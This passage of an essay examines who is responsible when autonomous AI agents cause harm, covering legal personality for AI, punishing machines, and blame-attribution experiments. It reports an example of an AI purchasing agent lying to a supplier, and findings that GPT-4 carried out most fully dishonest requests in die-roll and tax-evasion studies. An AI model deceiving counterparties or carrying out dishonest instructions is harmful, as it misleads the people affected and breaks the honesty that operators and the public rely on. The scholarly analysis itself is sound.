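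Parliament would also have to decide which AI systems qualified. A threshold based on autonomy would be hard to apply, since the same model can draft a letter for a person to check in one task and negotiate by itself in the next. Registration would be easier to check, as it is for companies, but the owner would then decide whether an agent became a legal person. Owners would have most reason to register the agents most likely to cause expensive harm.

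Until Parliament changes the law, an AI system in England and Wales is legally a tool, and any compensation has to come from the people and companies behind it.

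## Whether a legal actor fills the responsibility gap

Most of these laws and bills are about who should pay, but the responsibility gap is also about blame. Teubner presents legal status for software as an answer to the gap, which raises the question of how much of it that status would close.

### Two questions about responsibility

Matthias and Teubner both describe software whose behaviour its makers cannot predict, expect society to go on using it, and object to treating its decisions as the operator's own. But Matthias asked in 2004 who had enough control over the machine to deserve to be called responsible, while Teubner asks to whom or what the law should attribute the act so that victims have someone to claim from.

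A statute that made the manufacturer pay the supplier would answer Teubner's question but not Matthias's, because the managers still would not have known about the lie at the time. Conversely, if a bankrupt hacker turned out to have tampered with the agent, the hacker would be to blame, but there might be nobody who could pay the supplier.

So writers in the two literatures often talk past each other, but they also have a real disagreement. Leibo and colleagues reject the distinction between moral and legal persons, and regard both as statuses that a community confers because they are useful. On their view, an AI agent could be culpable without anyone deciding whether it was conscious. But some useful attributions are unjust. If the manufacturer sacked the employee who set the agent's goal, this might satisfy the supplier, and the publicity might make other firms more careful. It would still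 be wrong, because the employee did nothing careless. A pragmatist could reply that communities that scapegoat people do badly in the long run. That may be true, but the employee would object to being blamed without having been careless, whatever the effect on the community.

Attribution can nevertheless change who deserves blame later. A manufacturer that has to pay for its agent's lies may assign a manager to check what the agent tells other firms. If the manager skips the checks and the agent lies again, the manager is to blame. The law has not made anyone guilty of the first lie, but it has led the company to create a duty that the manager can be blamed for neglecting. This is the best reason to think that functional attribution can narrow the culpability gap, but the effect depends on the operator having to pay, not on the agent having legal status.

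### An attempt to join the two

In a 2007 dissertation, Matthias proposed making some machines legally responsible. *Bridging the Accountability Gap* (Koops, Hildebrandt and Jaquet-Chiffelle, 2010) discusses his proposal alongside Teubner's theory. Matthias set five conditions for legal responsibility: intentionality, responsiveness to causes, desires about one's own desires, legal sanity, and the ability to tell intended consequences from merely foreseeable ones. He interpreted them functionally, by asking whether holding the machine responsible would serve the law's purposes. A machine that could learn from court decisions, manage a bank account and take out insurance could then pay damages as people do.

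Koops and colleagues find this fairly convincing for contracts and torts but not for crimes, so they distinguish limited from full legal personality. A limited legal person can make contracts and pay compensation or administrative fines, while a full legal person can also commit crimes and bear moral guilt. They argue that full personality requires self-consciousness, because calling someone to account means getting them to reflect on what they did as their own act. Software that merely adapts to its surroundings does not reflect in this way. They also object to Teubner's broader programme, because trees and animals cannot explain their behaviour in court.

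They propose three stages. First, courts could stretch existing law to cover the software of 2010, for instance by treating a user's general intention to trade through a program as covering each contract it made. Second, if this stretched the law too far, legislatures might give software agents limited personality with strict liability, list them in a public register and let them build up funds from a small commission on each deal. Third, software could get full personality only once it was self-conscious. Until then, the software could be liable for a harm in private law, while a human being, company or public body was liable for the same harm in criminal law.

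This division is sensible because it does not rely on one legal status to settle both payment and guilt. But the criminal half needs a person or organisation that deserves punishment, and in a true culpability gap there is none. In the supplier case, a court could convict the manufacturer only under a rule that did not require fault.

Filling the private half of the gap takes money. If the purchasing agent earned a commission of 0.1 per cent on €10 million of purchases a year, it would take 200 years to save the €2 million it owed the supplier, so insurance would have to cover nearly all of the debt. Koops and colleagues also discuss a 1996 proposal by Curtis Karnow that relies on insurance alone. Karnow argued that when many programs together cause harm that nobody could foresee, naming one of them as the legal cause is an arbitrary fiction. He proposed certifying and insuring agents, and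 paying victims even where no court could establish a legal cause.

### One gap at a time

The table below compares two kinds of legal status. With partial capacity, the agent can commit a wrong and the operator pays. With full personality, here meaning the status of a limited company, the agent pays from its own assets and its owner does not have to cover any shortfall. The first column lists the four gaps that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish, together with the liability gap and Danaher's retribution gap.

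| Gap | Partial capacity | Full personality |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Closes it if the agent breached a duty and the operator can pay | Closes it up to the value of the agent's assets |
| Culpability | Leaves it open, though operators may create duties that people can later neglect | Leaves it open unless the agent is capable of guilt |
| Moral accountability | Gives the operator a reason to find the cause, but not to share it | Provides a defendant to question, but may make records harder to get |
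| Public accountability | Makes a government body pay without making it explain | Lets officials present the decision as someone else's |
| Active responsibility | Gives the operator a strong reason to prevent harm and the developer a weaker one | Weakens the owner's reason if the agent has little money |
| Retribution | Identifies a wrongdoer that nobody can punish | Provides a defendant to punish |

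Neither legal status directly affects an AI agent's culpability, which depends on whether the agent meets List's conditions for moral responsibility. Registering an agent that does not meet them would not make it culpable.

Full personality would let the supplier's lawyers question the agent in court, which seems to offer more for moral accountability. Today's AI agents can answer, unlike a tree, but their answers may be unreliable, and the developer's and operator's records are better evidence. If the agent were the only defendant, the supplier might get fewer of those records, because the two companies would not be parties to the case and courts are generally more willing to order documents from parties than from outsiders.

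Public accountability is the clearest case where payment is not enough. Someone who loses welfare benefits because of a faulty program needs the money back, but voters also need to know what rule the government has been applying to everyone else. If the program had partial legal capacity, the agency could still settle the individual claim and keep the program secret. A duty to publish the rule and explain decisions would address this directly, and would work equally well if the law treated the program as a tool.

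### Punishing an AI system

In a retribution gap, people are angry about a harm but have no culprit to punish, and some writers propose punishing the machine. In *Robot Criminals*, Ying Hu argues for holding a robot criminally liable if it can make moral decisions, act on them and communicate its reasons. A conviction would censure the wrong and might relieve the victim's distress, even where no human was sufficiently at fault. Makers, trainers and owners would remain liable for their own crimes. Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, also disputes Sparrow's conclusion that there would be no appropriate subject of punishment.

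Today's AI agents can easily communicate reasons, but a court applying Hu's second condition would face the same difficulty as with List's. It would have to establish that those reasons had influenced what the agent did.

Supporters of punishing AI agents often compare them to companies. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) quote several of these supporters, including Lawrence Solum, who notes that companies are criminally liable although they are not human. Chopra and White add that punishing one artificial agent could educate others, just as companies take notice when a court punishes another company. But a fine influences a company through its owners and managers. Another AI agent might read about the conviction, but its developer could teach it the rule directly, without a conviction.

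Another argument appeals to the victim's feelings. According to *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2021), the legal scholar Christina Mulligan has defended revenge against robots, arguing that it could give victims psychological satisfaction. Matthias went further in 2007 and wrote that retribution against a machine succeeds if the victim feels adequately satisfied. Koops and colleagues reply that this would be difficult to put into practice and does not fit what criminal lawyers mean by retribution. They are right about retribution, because a victim's forgiveness does not reduce the punishment an offender deserves.

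Punishing a machine may still not give people the satisfaction they want. *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm* (Eng and Yam, 2026) reports experiments in which people punished machines for wrongdoing but got less sense of justice from it than from punishing humans. The experiments tested whether this is because people punish to send the offender a message or to make the offender suffer. Either purpose would explain the weaker sense of justice if people doubt that a machine can take in a message or suffer.

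Punishing AI systems would also require radical changes to criminal law, which is built around human states of mind. Legislatures could achieve most of the practical benefits by adjusting the offences that apply to people and companies and by widening civil liability. Where someone deliberately uses an AI agent to commit a crime, the doctrine of innocent agency, on which *Operational Agency* draws, already provides a suitable model. Under this doctrine, a court can convict an adult who sends a small child to steal a purse without convicting the child.

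### Blame without understanding

Blaming an AI agent may serve a purpose even if the agent cannot understand blame. However, it may not lead to the shame and amends that blame can prompt in a person, and an apology that an AI agent writes within seconds is a poor substitute for them.

But people also use blame to show others that an act was wrong, and this works even if the target doesn't understand it. A court could declare publicly that the message was false and that nobody should have sent it. The supplier lost its customers because they believed the message, so this declaration might help it more than a criminal conviction would. The court would not need a guilty AI agent, because it would be judging the message.

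People may also criticise an AI agent in order to change it, and their criticism is useful if it leads engineers to retrain the agent and it stops lying. But the engineers are then correcting a fault, as they might adjust a lift that keeps stopping at the wrong floor. They need to know what caused the lie, not whether the agent deserved anger. The more serious objection to blaming AI agents is that people may then blame the humans behind them less.

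### Whether blaming the AI spares people

In the largest experiment on this question, Lima and colleagues surveyed 3,315 Americans. Each read about a supervised or fully autonomous AI program, robot or human that committed a harmful act in medicine or war. On a four-point scale, participants' wish to punish averaged 1.42 for the machines and 2.41 for the humans. They thought the machines were hardly aware of what they had done (0.54, compared with 1.92 for the humans).

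Their other answers are hard to reconcile with a wish to punish. On a five-point scale centred on zero, they opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96) and doubted that punishing machines would deter them (−0.75) or serve as retribution (−0.89). They were more hopeful that machines could learn from their mistakes (0.55). Some may therefore have used "punish" to mean something closer to repair.

Participants also blamed the people and companies involved. They held the machine's supervisor less responsible when the machine was autonomous than when it was supervised, but they held other associated parties, such as the manufacturer, more responsible.

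Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, used a story much like the supplier case. A user asks an AI system to make money, and the system does so by hacking bank accounts. Fifty participants rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 on average and the user's at 45. In a second study with about 160 participants, those who read that the user had told the AI to hack the accounts rated the user's blame at 87 and the AI's at 47. When the AI chose to hack the accounts by itself, the user's blame fell to 50. This drop does not show that the AI shielded the user, because asking for money is much less wrong than asking for accounts to be hacked. The user with the innocent request still received half the maximum blame, and the manufacturer could expect similar treatment from the public, however careful it had been.

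A later experiment in the same paper added the developer to the story. Participants saw the developer as an important cause and the user as less of one, but their view of the AI's part did not change. So one human party may shield another at least as well as a machine does. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found a similar trade-off, in which blaming one party reduced the blame for the other, regardless of which was the machine.

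How researchers ask the question also matters. Joo's *It's the AI's fault, not mine* reports three studies on AI systems that seem to have minds. In the first, 180 people divided 100 per cent of the responsibility for real-life failures, such as software that labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas, among parties including the AI and the company. For each extra point of "mind" they saw in the AI on a seven-point scale, participants gave it about 3.8 percentage points more of the responsibility and the company about 3 points less.

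In the second study, Joo described the AI to some of the 163 participants as a tall 30-year-old who liked hiking and had a dog. Participants rated each party separately this time. Those given the description blamed the AI more than the others did, but they did not blame the company any less. In the third study, 101 people again divided 100 per cent of the blame, and the company's share again fell when the AI had a personality, though the drop was barely statistically significant on a one-sided test. Even when the AI had a personality, they blamed the company more.

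Participants in Joo's study blamed the company less only when they had to divide a fixed amount of blame. This fits Kiener's view that holding one party responsible need not make another less responsible. Courts, however, often have to divide a fixed sum of damages between defendants. Treating an AI agent as an actor may therefore have little effect on how much people morally blame a company, but still reduce the damages the company pays if the agent counts as a separate party.

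### Delegating to escape punishment

Unlike studies that only collect ratings, *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) put real money at stake in an experiment with 149 people at a German university. Participants solved puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another person's payment. The delegate was another participant for some and an algorithm that performed equally well for others. The person affected could raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to €4.

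After a failure, people who had relied on their own answers received an average reward of €0.85, while those who had delegated to the algorithm received €1.30. Delegating to a human made no significant difference (€0.73 against €0.83). Feier and colleagues conclude that machines may help people to evade punishment. However, the effect is small, and people who failed still received a reward on average. A direct comparison of the two differences would also be stronger evidence than finding that one is significant and the other is not. Participants did not seem to exploit the advantage, since 56 per cent delegated to the algorithm and 46 per cent to a human, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

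People may also lose this protection if they keep some control. Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues report in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* that observers blame a human more for an AI's error if the human could have taken over, even in theory. A manufacturer that could review its agent's messages but did not would probably attract more blame than one that had no way to review them. Avoiding blame would be a bad reason to leave out the controls, and a liability rule should not reward manufacturers for doing so.

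### Delegation and dishonesty

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), 597 participants rolled a die in private and were paid one US cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. Of those who reported their own rolls, 95 per cent were honest. That share fell to about 75 per cent among those who had to give a machine exact rules for what to report, about half among those who chose examples for it to learn from, and about 15 per cent among those who only set a dial anywhere from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

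The last figure probably exaggerates the effect, because Köbis and colleagues counted six of the dial's seven settings as at least partly dishonest. Still, the pattern suggests that people are more willing to profit from a lie when they do not have to state it explicitly. Operators usually give an AI agent a goal rather than a list of steps, as the manufacturer did when it asked for a better price.

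The results were less worrying when people wrote instructions, which is closer to how they use AI agents now. About a quarter of the 390 people who did so asked for some cheating, and they did not ask for more of it from machines than from humans. But in the die-roll task, GPT-4 carried out 93 per cent of the fully dishonest requests and humans only 42 per cent, according to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*. In a game about tax evasion, the figures were 61 and 26 per cent. Newer models may refuse more often, but a company that replaces its staff with AI agents loses whatever protection its employees gave it by refusing to lie.

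A rule that makes the operator pay would remove the financial advantage of giving a vague goal and not asking how the agent met it. Giving the agent full legal personality with limited liability would increase that advantage. Neither would necessarily affect the other motive Köbis and colleagues discuss, people's wish to avoid seeing themselves as dishonest.

### When jurors cannot blame the AI

None of these experiments varied the AI's legal status. People may respond quite differently to an AI described as having a dog and a favourite film than to one with a registration number and a bank account. Lima and colleagues found that people who were more willing to let machines own assets also wanted to punish them more, but the correlation was very weak (0.11), and it cannot show that legal status would change anyone's mind. A survey also cannot establish who deserves blame. If most participants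 blamed the employee who set the purchasing agent's goal, they would be wrong, but their view would still be useful for a legislature to know.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of legal status so far. In it, 199 Americans acted as jurors, each judging two of four cases, such as a fake kidnapping in which criminals cloned a woman's voice from her online videos. The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself, and 36 per cent gave the AI some of it. The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

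Some of the blame that jurors had assigned to the AI often went to the user or the victim, not back to the company as opponents of AI personality might expect. Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage" and find it in between 27 and 73 per cent of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, depending on how they calculate it.

A juror can cause such a leak without thinking any worse of the victim. Suppose a juror assigns 40 per cent of the fault to the victim, 30 to the company, 10 to the user and 20 to the AI. If the juror has to leave out the AI and keeps the other shares in proportion, the victim's share rises to 50 per cent. In some American states, a victim who is at least half at fault recovers nothing. The table shows the outcome in such a state for a victim who lost $100,000, if each defendant paid only for its own share and only the AI lacked money.

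| Treatment of the AI's 20 per cent | Victim's share of fault | Victim recovers |
|---|---|---|
| The juror spreads it over the others in proportion | 50% | $0 |
| The AI is a legal person without assets | 40% | $40,000 |
| The law adds it to the company's share | 40% | $60,000 |

In this example, the victim does better if the AI is a penniless legal person than if it has no legal status. This counts against the view that refusing personality always protects victims. But the result depends on a sharp cut-off that many legal systems do not have. English courts, for example, reduce a victim's damages in line with the victim's own fault, and juries rarely decide civil cases in England.

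Nguyen and colleagues suggest letting the victim collect the whole award from any party that deployed or used generative AI without reasonable care. This would help when blame shifts to a user who has no money. It would not help a victim whose own share of the blame exceeded the cut-off, or one like the supplier, who was harmed by companies that had taken reasonable care.

Partial capacity would address the gap more directly. Jurors could find the AI agent at fault, as many of them evidently want to, and the law would make the operator pay the damages. A legislature could get the same result without giving the agent any legal status, by instructing juries to treat any fault they find in the agent as the operator's.
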